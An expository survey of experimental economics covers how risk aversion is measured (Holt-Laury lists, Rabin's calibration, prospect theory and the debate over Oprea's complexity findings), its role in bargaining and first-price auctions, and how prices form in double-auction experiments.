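(When *r* is 1, the logarithm of *x* takes its place.) A person with *r* = 0 cares only about the average payoff and is called risk-neutral. A positive *r* means the person is risk-averse, and a negative *r* means they prefer risk. The square root corresponds to *r* = 1/2. Multiplying every prize by the same number multiplies every utility by the same factor, so it never changes a choice. Someone who is indifferent between $9 and the coin flip above is also indifferent between $900 and a coin flip between $400 and $1,600.

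### Ten choices between two lotteries

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) introduced the best-known way to estimate *r*. Subjects are given a list of ten choices between a safe option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter then picks one row at random and plays out the option the subject chose there.

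If the chance of the higher prize is *p*, option A pays 1.60 + 0.40*p* on average and option B pays 0.10 + 3.75*p*. These are equal when *p* is about 0.45, between the fourth and fifth rows:

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
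| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person therefore takes the safe option four times before switching, and a person with square-root utility takes it six times. Four safe choices imply a value of *r* between −0.15 and 0.15, five imply a value between 0.15 and 0.41, and six imply a value between 0.41 and 0.68.

Holt and Laury recruited students and some business-school faculty, and multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original prizes, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. In most of the sessions with large prizes, subjects made the choices first for imaginary money and then for real money.

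| Prizes multiplied by | Average safe choices, imaginary money | Average safe choices, real money | People playing for real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.2 | 175 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 150 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 19 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 18 |

The first row covers the subjects in the sessions with 20-fold prizes. Even when no prize exceeded $4, about two thirds of subjects made more than four safe choices. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 subjects refused the risky option until the $346.50 was certain. People answering about imaginary money evidently did not foresee how cautious they would become with real money.

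The results contradict constant relative risk aversion, under which multiplying the prizes should have made no difference to people's choices. Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible utility function, in which relative risk aversion rises with the stakes. It matched most of the average choices for prizes from a few dollars to a few hundred.

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, subjects always made the low-stakes choices first, and Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that this could have affected their later choices. In a sequel, Holt and Laury (2005) accepted the criticism and ran a new experiment without the earlier task. Larger real prizes still made people more cautious.

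### Rabin's calibration argument

Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if utility depends on a person's total wealth, using curved utility to explain caution over a few dollars has absurd consequences.

Suppose that a person, however rich or poor, would refuse a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. Winning $110 would then add no more utility than losing $100 would take away, so an average dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as an average dollar of the loss. The same reasoning applies once the person is $110 richer, and again after each further $110, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh at each step. After 100 steps the person is only $11,000 richer, but an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start.

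To see what this implies for large gambles, measure utility so that the person's last $100 is worth 100 units. Any prize, however large, then adds at most

110 × [10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …] = 1,100 units

The value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth with every $110 lost, so losing $1,000 takes away about 1,500 units of value or more. This person should therefore refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning a billion dollars.

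Almost nobody would turn down that bet, though plenty of people would turn down the small one, so their caution over small sums must have some other cause. Holt and Laury found the same problem in their data. An exponential utility curve steep enough to predict five safe choices at low stakes predicts nine when the prizes are 20 times larger, but subjects made only six on average.

One reply is to assume that people judge the prizes in each gamble separately from their wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) attributes this reply to James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. If utility depends on income, refusing a small gamble today implies nothing about the value of a dollar to someone $11,000 richer. Holt and Laury's results give this some support, since winning a large sum hardly changed their subjects' later choices over small sums. But the assumption contradicts the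 traditional view that a rational person cares only about final wealth.

Expected utility theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that drop this rule, so dropping it is not enough by itself to answer them. Rabin himself thought that loss aversion, which gives a loss more weight than an equal gain, was the main cause of caution over small gambles.

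### Prospect theory

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. The 1992 version values an outcome *x* at

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The number 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion. People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A probability *p* receives the weight

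*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / [*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*]^(1/*c*)

where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These famous numbers are medians from only 25 graduate students, who made imaginary choices.

Take Rabin's coin flip again. Winning $110 has a value of 62.6 and losing $100 a value of −129.5. A probability of one half gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the gamble is worth

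0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −32

and the person refuses it. They would accept if the prize were above about $274. Because the exponent is the same for gains and losses, the prize always has to be about 2.74 times the loss, whatever the stakes. A possible loss of $1,000 therefore calls for a prize of about $2,740. The theory can explain why people refuse the small gamble without implying that they would refuse a billion dollars.

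Probability weighting produces what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. The table shows the sure amount that the formulas make equivalent to each gamble:

| Gamble | Average payoff | Equivalent sure amount | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeking |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | Averse |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 | Averse |
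| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 | Seeking |

The same person could thus buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which a utility curve that always flattens cannot explain.

### How common is loss aversion?

Later estimates of loss aversion are close to the 1992 figure on average. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Camerer (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval for the mean of 1.82 to 2.10. Individual estimates varied much more widely, and differences in study design explained little of the variation.

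Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Camerer (2024) found that about half of the people they surveyed were loss-tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains, although a mean near 2 might suggest that nearly everyone does the opposite. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* reports their three surveys of representative samples of Americans, with 3,000 people in all and real money at stake. Many people accepted gambles that lost money on average. Experts had predicted that 70–90% would be loss-averse.

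The difference may be due to who took part. Most earlier studies used students, and in the surveys loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. This pattern counts against the view that loss aversion is a simple mistake, since such people should make fewer mistakes. It also means that estimates from university laboratories are a poor guide to loss aversion in the general public.

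### Gambles without risk

Ryan Oprea, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has argued that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory has little to do with risk. In the experiment reported in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), subjects are shown a gamble as 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and ten containing nothing. In the lottery version, the subject receives the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the subject receives the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror involves the same arithmetic as a lottery but no risk, so valuing it at anything except $22.50 is a mistake.

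These mistakes followed the pattern that prospect theory predicts for lotteries. Subjects overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes, undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. By Oprea's measure, this fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. In one task, half the boxes took away $10 and half paid a larger sum. The mirror therefore paid a certain profit, but subjects still turned it down unless the larger sum was well above $10.

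People who departed further from average values in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that both kinds of departure come largely from shortcuts that people use when something is hard to value. Simplifying the arithmetic made little difference. However, when the subjects were students and the stakes were five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions, and apparent loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

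The critics' main objection is that many subjects misunderstood the mirrors. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of subjects made at least one error in the comprehension questions. The median subject among the other 25% valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of all subjects valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount. The figure in earlier experiments was about 3%.

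Careless answers can also resemble the fourfold pattern. The correct value of a mirror with ten full boxes is $2.50, near the bottom of the range of possible answers, so a random answer will probably be too high. With 90 full boxes, it will probably be too low. People who answer carelessly in both versions will also contribute to a correlation between them.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach subjects the rules, and that errors fell sharply as subjects worked through them. The critics' result also depended on using the median. On average, even subjects who made no comprehension errors misvalued mirrors in the direction of prospect theory, and their mistakes in the two versions remained correlated. This does not fully answer the point about carelessness, because a careless minority can shift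 the average without shifting the median. Of the subjects with no comprehension errors, 12.4% still valued at least one worse prospect above a better one.

Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, since random answers pull the results towards 50% and away from any pattern. The evidence from these choices also conflicts. George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, while Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which the results for the two were nearly identical.

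### Testing for confusion

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran larger experiments, with more than 4,000 subjects in all, to measure the confusion directly. Some choices were between a sure sum and a real gamble. Others had the same format but no risk, so one option paid more. In one version of the main experiment, subjects chose first and explained afterwards what each option would pay. They picked the sure sum in 76% of the risky choices and its counterpart in 64% of the riskless ones. Choosing by average payoff would have given 50% in both. This looked much like Oprea's result.

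Other subjects had to work out what each option would pay before they chose. Mistakes in the riskless choices fell from 24% to 11%, and those choices resembled the risky ones much less, but subjects remained as cautious as before in the risky choices. Subjects got 97% of the riskless choices right when they had described them correctly, and 65% when they had not. In a further experiment, a red box on the screen reminded subjects that a task involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that people had treated riskless tasks as gambles mainly because they mistook them for gambles.

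These results weaken the case that caution over small gambles is just a response to complexity. The cautious choices may still have included mistakes, since checking subjects' descriptions missed about a quarter of the errors in the riskless tasks. The experiments tested aversion to small risks and a related anomaly, so they leave open how much of the fourfold pattern and of loss aversion comes from complexity.

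Even if Oprea is right about the cause, prospect theory may still describe what people do. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational or as confined to risk. They derived it from general features of perception, such as the way people notice changes in temperature more than the temperature itself. On this view, finding the pattern in mirrors supports the theory. The cause matters more for policy, because a government that wants to respect people's dislike of losses should first find out whether they would still have it once they understood the choice.

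### Do different measures agree?

Measures of risk aversion are fairly consistent when people repeat the same task. Almost half of Holt and Laury's subjects who faced high real stakes made the same number of safe choices in the first and last low-stakes lists, and most of the others changed by only one. Group averages also agree reasonably well across tasks. Holt and Laury put typical values of *r* at 0.3–0.5 and cite estimates of 0.45 from simple games and 0.48–0.67 from laboratory auctions.

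Agreement is much worse between different measures of the same person. People typically ask a high price to sell a lottery ticket, as if they enjoyed risk, but offer a low price to buy the same ticket, as if they disliked it. Oprea found that asking subjects to state a price instead of choosing from a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

Andreas Pedroni and colleagues tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), in which 1,507 people completed six tasks. People who were more cautious than others in one task were often not so in the next, and estimates of the prospect-theory parameters were also inconsistent. Renato Frey and colleagues gave the same people a wider set of 39 measures, and found that people's stated willingness to take risks was only weakly related to what they did in the tasks. The self-reports agreed with each other better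 than the tasks did, and were stable when some participants answered again six months later.

Part of the disagreement must be noise, because a single list of ten choices gives only a rough estimate. Pedroni and colleagues also found that people used different strategies in different tasks, and more careful measurement would not remove that difference. Holt and Laury advise using the same task whenever comparing people or groups. A researcher who uses a player's *r* from a list of lotteries to explain that player's bids or demands is assuming that risk aversion stays the same across tasks, which is not true of most people.

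## Risk aversion in bargaining and auctions

In theory, people who dislike risk should settle for less when they bargain, to avoid losing the deal, and bid more at auctions, to avoid losing the good.

### What caution costs a bargainer

Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains in utility, shows how much caution should cost. Suppose two people divide a pie of size 1. One is risk-neutral. The other gets a share *x*, with a utility of *x*^*a*, where *a* is 1 − *r* in the notation of the previous section. The product *x*^*a* (1 − *x*) is largest when

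*x* = *a* / (1 + *a*)

A risk-neutral player (*a* = 1) gets half, but a player with square-root utility (*a* = 1/2) only a third. Holt and Laury's typical values of *r*, from 0.3 to 0.5, imply shares from 41% down to 33%. If both players are equally risk-averse, they split the pie equally.

The cautious player gets less because they have less to gain by holding out. Starting from an equal split, an extra 1% of the pie raises the risk-neutral player's utility by 2% but the cautious player's square-root utility by only 1%. The risk-neutral player would therefore accept twice the risk of losing the deal to get it. When the cautious player has a third and the other has two thirds, the extra 1% raises each player's utility by about 1.5%.

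Roth notes that the other standard theories, including Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, also predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage. The exception is when an agreement could turn out worse than no deal, because a risk-averse player then needs better terms to agree at all.

The prediction also depends on other assumptions. Volij and Winter (2002) describe a case outside expected utility theory in which greater risk aversion increases a player's share. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, shows that when players have private information, one player's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent, and a player may want to seem more cautious than they are.

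### A small effect in the laboratory

In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985; final version 1988) tested the standard prediction and its exception in three experiments. They first measured subjects' risk aversion with choices such as one between a sure $5 and a lottery paying either $16 or $4. More risk-averse subjects then bargained with less risk-averse ones over lottery tickets. If they agreed, each player won either a large or a small prize. Otherwise, each got a fixed disagreement payment, which was below the small prize in one game and above it in the other.

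For example, suppose the prizes are $16 and $4, and a risk-averse player with square-root utility bargains with a risk-neutral one. If each gets $9 when they disagree, the risk-averse player needs a 50% chance of the large prize to be as well off as with no deal, while the other needs about 42%. Nash's solution splits the remaining 8% equally, which gives the risk-averse player a 54% chance. If each gets $1 when they disagree, the risk-averse player's chance is only 37.5%.

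Agreements differed between the two games in the predicted direction, but the effect was smaller than some focal-point effects in earlier experiments. This is awkward for the standard theories, in which such agreements vary only with attitudes to risk, not with what players know about each other's prizes. Roth left open whether larger prizes would produce a larger effect. This is plausible, since Holt and Laury found that people become more cautious as stakes rise.

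Bearing risk in the agreement itself can also help a bargainer. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, had pairs negotiate a fixed payment to one player, while the other received whatever was left of a pie of uncertain size. The players who bore the risk could gain from it, as the theory allows. However, the less risk-averse among them gained the most, although in theory the more risk-averse should have demanded more compensation.

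### Do lottery tickets make people risk-neutral?

Murnighan and colleagues added a third possible payoff so that attitudes to risk would matter. Earlier experiments used two payoffs to make them irrelevant. A player with a chance *p* of winning a high prize *H* instead of a low prize *L* has an expected utility of

*p* · *u*(*H*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*L*)

This rises in a straight line with *p*, however curved *u* is, so twice as many tickets are worth twice as much. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, explain that experimenters can also use tickets to create other attitudes to risk. Suppose a subject who earns *m* points wins the prize with probability (*m*/2)². One point gives a 25% chance of winning, while a coin flip between zero and two points gives a 50% chance, so even a cautious subject should prefer the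 coin flip.

The binary lottery method works only if subjects treat an even chance of 80 tickets or none as equivalent to 40 tickets for certain. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found larger departures from risk neutrality with tickets than with money. In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013), however, Glenn Harrison and colleagues reported a significant shift towards risk neutrality.

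Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg a version of Holt and Laury's list with tokens in place of money. Each token added one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. If this procedure had made them risk neutral, they would all have switched to the risky option after the fourth row, but only 17% did. In earlier experiments with cash in the same laboratory, 15–26% had done so. In a second task, 34% made the risk-neutral choice, and only a tenth did so in both tasks.

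Mistakes in this experiment cost subjects little. Choosing the wrong option in the fifth row reduced expected earnings by less than one cent, given the chance that this row would count. But the low cost of mistakes is unlikely to explain by itself why 74% of subjects were on the cautious side and only 9% on the other.

These doubts do not undermine Roth and Malouf's finding about information. All their subjects bargained over tickets, so a failure of the method would not explain why the results changed when players knew each other's prizes.

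### Are fair offers only caution?

Risk aversion might also explain why proposers in the ultimatum game offer so much. But responders refuse very low offers so often that even a selfish, risk-neutral proposer does better by offering more, so risk aversion isn't needed to explain why proposers avoid those offers.

It is harder to explain why so many people offer 50% instead of 40%. Hardly anyone refuses an equal split, so it leaves the proposer with an almost certain 50%. An offer of 40% leaves 60%, and earns more on average if responders accept it more than five times in six. For a proposer with square-root utility, the acceptance rate has to be above 91%:

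| Acceptance rate for an offer of 40% | Best choice if risk-neutral | Best choice with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Offer 50% | Offer 50% |
| 90% | Offer 40% | Offer 50% |
| 95% | Offer 40% | Offer 40% |

If responders accept 95% of offers of 40%, only proposers with *r* above about 0.72 should offer half, which is well above Holt and Laury's typical values. Risk aversion could therefore explain many equal offers or few, depending on a difference in acceptance rates that would take a few hundred offers of 40% to measure. It cannot explain gifts in the dictator game, where the proposer faces no risk.

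Proposers may also misjudge the risk of refusal. In *Fairness and risk in ultimatum bargaining*, Hyndman and Walker (2022) had pairs divide lottery tickets for a prize that only one of them could win. Responders demanded a larger share of the tickets than they did of money, but proposers offered a smaller share. The researchers attribute the higher demands to risk aversion and concern about the fairness of the final outcome, and suggest that proposers may not have known or correctly guessed these preferences.

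The final outcome might matter to a responder who is averse to inequality. For example, a responder with an envy weight of 1/2 and no guilt would refuse less than a quarter of a sum of money. With a fraction *s* of the tickets, the same responder gains 1 by winning and loses 1/2 from envy when the other player wins. The average is *s* − (1 − *s*)/2, which is negative when *s* is below 1/3, so the responder should refuse less than a third of the tickets.

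### Bargaining over losses

People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Camerer describes an experiment in which some subjects got $10 in advance and then chose between losing $5 for certain and a coin flip to lose $10 or nothing. Others got nothing in advance and chose between gaining $5 for certain and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. Both groups faced the same possible final amounts, but the first group gambled more often.

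Prospect theory predicts this difference. Tversky and Kahneman's formulas give the certain loss a value of −9.3 and the risky one −7.7, so the theory predicts that people will choose the gamble. For gains, the sure $5 has a value of 4.1 and the gamble 3.2.

Two experimental studies that Camerer cites found that bargainers were more willing to risk disagreement when dividing losses than when dividing gains. A union might therefore resist a pay cut more stubbornly than it would press for a rise of the same size, even though a strike would be equally costly in both cases.

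Avoiding losses can also help players coordinate. Gérard Cachon and Camerer found that in some games with several equilibria, players expected each other to choose one in which nobody lost money.

### How much to bid

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits a bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the good is worth to them but not what it is worth to the others. (Goods with a single uncertain value for everyone create a further problem, the winner's curse, which a later section covers.)

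Suppose there are *n* bidders, and their values are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. If the others all bid the same fraction of their values, the chance of beating one of them rises in proportion to the bid *b*, and the chance of beating all of them in proportion to *b*^(*n* − 1). A bidder with value *v* and utility *x*^*a* therefore chooses *b* to maximise

(*v* − *b*)^*a* · *b*^(*n* − 1)

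Raising the bid slightly increases the chance of winning by a proportion (*n* − 1)/*b* and reduces the utility of winning by a proportion *a*/(*v* − *b*). These balance when

*b* = *v* (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + *a*)

The formula doesn't depend on the fraction the others bid, so if everyone has the same *a*, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use this rule. With four bidders, a risk-neutral bidder bids 0.75 of their value and one with *a* = 1/2 bids 0.857 of it.

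James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker ran auctions like this in the 1980s and found that subjects typically bid more than the risk-neutral amount, which they attributed to risk aversion. Berg and colleagues later pooled data from three research teams' cash auctions with four bidders. On average, bids rose by about 86 cents for each extra dollar of value, almost exactly the slope that *a* = 1/2 predicts. But subjects with low values bid more than this formula allows, perhaps because some of them enjoyed winning.

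### Removing the risk

If risk aversion causes overbidding, paying subjects in lottery tickets should prevent it. The same three teams tried this, and Berg and colleagues report how much faster bids rose with value than they should have for risk-neutral bidders. Adding the predicted 0.75 gives these slopes:

| Payment and earlier experience | Increase in bid per unit of value |
|---|---|
| Cash | 0.857 |
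| Tickets, after cash auctions | 0.860 |
| Tickets, no earlier auctions | 0.804 |
| Tickets, after similar ticket auctions | 0.757 |
| Tickets, after second-price ticket auctions | 0.739 |
| Risk-neutral prediction | 0.750 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid one's true value. Subjects could therefore get used to tickets without also having to work out a strategy. Subjects who had this practice, or who had already taken part in first-price auctions with tickets, then bid close to the predicted slope. This supports risk aversion as an explanation for overbidding. But subjects who had first bid for cash kept bidding as before when the payment changed, so overbidding can persist after its original cause is gone. Tickets may have failed in Heidelberg partly because subjects there had no chance to get used to them.

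Another approach is to remove most of the risk. Oechssler and Sofianos describe an experiment in which Oliver Kirchkamp, Philipp Reiss and Abdolkarim Sadrieh paid subjects the average result of many auctions, for example 50, all played with the same bidding rule. Bids were much closer to the risk-neutral equilibrium. But averaging may also have made losing less unpleasant, since a single lost auction hardly affected the payment.

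### Cheap mistakes

Harrison argued in 1989 that overbidding costs subjects too little to reveal much about their preferences. Suppose values run from $0 to $10 and three risk-neutral opponents each bid 75% of their value. A risk-neutral bidder with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, and earns 15.6 cents on average. Bidding $4.29, as a risk-averse bidder with *a* = 1/2 would, earns 13.3 cents on average, a difference of about 2 cents that few people would notice.

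But this doesn't explain why subjects overbid rather than underbid. Bidding 54 cents too little instead of 54 cents too much would cost the same bidder only 1.6 cents, so if people make cheap mistakes more often, they should underbid at least as often as they overbid.

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) separated the two explanations by comparing two auctions with the same Nash equilibrium but different costs of bidding too much or too little. Overbidding was more common where it cost less, as Harrison's argument implies, but it occurred in both auctions. A quantal response model with risk aversion closely matched the average bids and their distribution, with similar parameters for the two auctions. A model in which people enjoy winning fitted reasonably well, but significantly worse than the one with risk aversion.

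The experiment could not distinguish risk aversion from a tendency to underweight the probability of winning. If a bidder treats a probability *p* as *p*², they maximise (*v* − *b*)*p*². The same bid maximises the square root of that expression, (*v* − *b*)^(1/2) · *p*, which is what a risk-averse bidder with *a* = 1/2 maximises. Goeree and colleagues found that their estimates for the two explanations were essentially equivalent.

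### Regret and limited reasoning

Bidders may also bid high because they expect to regret losing a good that they could have bought at a profit. This regret is stronger if they will learn the winning bid. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay found in 2007 that people bid more when they knew in advance that losers would see the winning bid. Risk aversion alone does not predict this increase, because the information does not change what bidders can earn in a single auction.

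Limited reasoning cannot explain overbidding in the standard experiment with uniform values. If level-0 players bid at random across the range of values, the chance of beating each of them rises in proportion to the bid, just as it does against opponents who follow the equilibrium. A risk-neutral level-1 player with three opponents therefore bids 0.75 of their value, as do players at higher levels. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri showed in 2007 that level models can explain overbidding when values are not uniform.

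*Going... going... wrong* (2021) tested level models in two unusual auctions where their predictions differ from equilibrium. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, a level-1 player should bid zero whether risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the model predicted bids well below those people made. In a modified first-price auction, risk aversion could bring the predictions closer to the data, so the experimenters estimated each subject's risk aversion in a separate task. Equilibrium still explained bidding better overall.

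Varying the number of bidders also tests whether risk aversion explains bids. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013) found that average bids were above the risk-neutral prediction in small auctions but below it in large ones. Risk aversion cannot explain the low bids, since it can only raise bids. But for bidders with high values, the average ratio of bid to value did not differ from the risk-neutral prediction. Harrison's argument may explain why other bidders took less care. In an auction with ten bidders, someone with a value in the middle of the range would win only one in 512 auctions in equilibrium, so bidding too little would cost them almost nothing.

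## How prices form in double auctions

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and either side may accept at any time, whereas in an ordinary auction only the buyers compete. Most stock exchanges use a version of the double auction. A single buyer and a single seller who don't know each other's values inevitably miss some worthwhile trades, but this problem should be smaller in a larger market, because a trader who holds out for too much may lose the deal to a rival.

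The standard prediction for a double auction is competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which supply equals demand. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin reported an experiment with a loosely organised market in which prices did not converge to equilibrium, and concluded that competitive theory was inadequate. Vernon Smith thought a failure would be more convincing under rules that favoured the theory, so he used a double auction and repeated it over several trading days, with fresh supply and demand each day. *Fast Convergence in the Double Oral Auction* (2015) quotes Smith's description of the outcome as "unbelievably consistent with competitive price theory".

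### The standard market

Hundreds of experiments followed Smith's, published in 1962, but nobody had measured across a large number of them how closely markets approach equilibrium. Lin, Camerer and colleagues did this with classroom records from MobLab, the company that also supplied their ultimatum games. The most common market in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* has five buyers and five sellers, who can each trade three units:

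| | First units | Second units | Third units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' values | 150, 147, 144, 141, 138 | 135, 132, 129, 126, 123 | 120, 117, 114, 111, 108 |
| Sellers' costs | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 |

The equilibrium can be found by ranking the values from highest to lowest and the costs from lowest to highest, then pairing them off. The thirteenth pair, with a value of 114 and a cost of 110, is the last worth trading, because the fourteenth has a value of 111 and a cost of 115. The market should therefore produce 13 trades at a price between 111 and 114, since buyers would want a fourteenth unit at any price below 111. The researchers use a price of 112, the midpoint between the thirteenth pair's cost and value. The traders see only their own values or costs, so none of them could work this out.

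Efficiency is the surplus the traders earn as a share of the most they could earn together. In this market the maximum is 676, the sum of the gaps between value and cost in the first 13 pairs. At a price of 112, sellers would get 416 of it and buyers 260.

Smith's alpha measures how far prices stray from equilibrium. If *E* is the equilibrium price and a period has *J* trades at prices *P*ⱼ, then

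*α* = √(Σ(*P*ⱼ − *E*)² / *J*) / *E*

For example, three trades at 100, 112 and 124 give an alpha of about 0.087, meaning a typical price is about 9% from equilibrium.

### Nine thousand trading periods

The data cover 9,023 trading periods, and 36% of the markets used the standard design. First prices averaged 15.3% above equilibrium. Within a period, prices then moved towards a level 1.7% above equilibrium. In the standard market, these would be prices of about 129 and 114. Students traded somewhat less than predicted, and the shortfall did not shrink with practice.

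Mean efficiency was 81.5% and mean alpha was 0.279. Median efficiency was higher because some very inefficient periods pulled down the mean. Average efficiency ranged from 72.7% in England to 86.0% in Spain.

Prices differed little between countries. Lin and colleagues attributed 27% of the variation in first prices and 18% of the variation in last prices to differences between countries, compared with 87% for ultimatum offers. The price estimates are imprecise, and the true figures could be as high as about 60%. Still, one would expect local norms to matter less when traders compete.

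The claim in Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* that the researchers "always got the same results" is roughly true of average closing prices, but not of individual markets, whose efficiency had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

### Three theories of how prices move

Competitive equilibrium predicts where prices should end up but not how they get there. Economists have proposed three main theories of what happens within a single trading period, which differ in how much thinking they assume traders do.

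Wilson (1984), in *On Equilibria of Bid-Ask Markets*, assumes that traders model each other. A buyer who waits may get a lower price, but a rival may take the deal first. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs have the most to lose, so they trade earliest. Traders also learn from every offer and delay, and the theory implies that past price changes don't help predict the next one. Wilson checked only some of the conditions for an equilibrium and warned that the construction might fail.

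In Daniel Friedman's simpler 1991 theory, traders learn from the bids and asks they see but assume that their own behaviour does not affect those offers. Those with the most to gain again trade first. Successive price changes should be positively correlated, so that a rise tends to follow a rise, presumably because traders revise their estimates gradually.

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated double auctions with zero-intelligence traders, computer programs that make random offers. At each step, the simulation picks a trader at random. A buyer bids a random price between the lowest price allowed and the value of the unit. A seller asks a random price between the cost of the unit and the highest price allowed. If a new bid is above the lowest ask, or a new ask is below the highest bid, the buyer and seller trade at the price of the older offer. The programs ignore past prices,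 yet their markets can be highly efficient.

Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues (2023) point out in *IEL-CDA Model* that the efficiency of zero-intelligence traders depends on a rule about their own behaviour that keeps them from trading at a loss. A double auction does not itself prevent such trades, although Gode and Sunder attributed the efficiency to the rules of the market.

Zero-intelligence markets also appear to converge. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, trace this to the order of trades. If the buyer with the highest remaining value always traded with the seller with the lowest remaining cost, the first price in the standard market could be anything from 50 to 150, the seventh anything from 80 to 132, and the thirteenth only 110 to 114. Random traders follow this order loosely, because buyers with high values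 tend to make higher bids and sellers with low costs tend to make lower asks. Prices therefore approach the equilibrium without any trader learning.

### Why random prices tend to reverse

If prices are random, a rise will usually be followed by a fall. Suppose that three successive prices, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, are independent and have the same variance *σ*². The two price changes are *p*₂ − *p*₁ and *p*₃ − *p*₂. The middle price enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, and it is the only thing they have in common. Their covariance is therefore −*σ*². Each change combines two independent prices, so its variance is 2*σ*². The correlation is

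−*σ*² / 2*σ*² = −0.5

A price that happens to be unusually high creates a rise before it and a fall after it. Zero-intelligence prices do not fit these assumptions exactly, because their range narrows as traders leave the market. Anufriev and colleagues simulated the standard market and found a correlation of −0.40 between successive price changes.

### Testing the theories

The theories also disagree about how a market loses potential gains. Either a worthwhile trade does not happen, or a unit that should not trade takes the place of one that should. For example, if a buyer who values a unit at 108 gets it instead of a buyer who values it at 120, the surplus falls by 12. In the two strategic theories, only the first kind of loss occurs.

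| | Traders model each other | Traders treat the market as nature | Zero intelligence | Classroom markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of successive price changes | 0 | Positive | About −0.5 | −0.457 |
| Do traders with the most to gain trade first? | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Correlation of about 0.5 |
| Share of losses due to the wrong units trading | None | None | Some | 47% |

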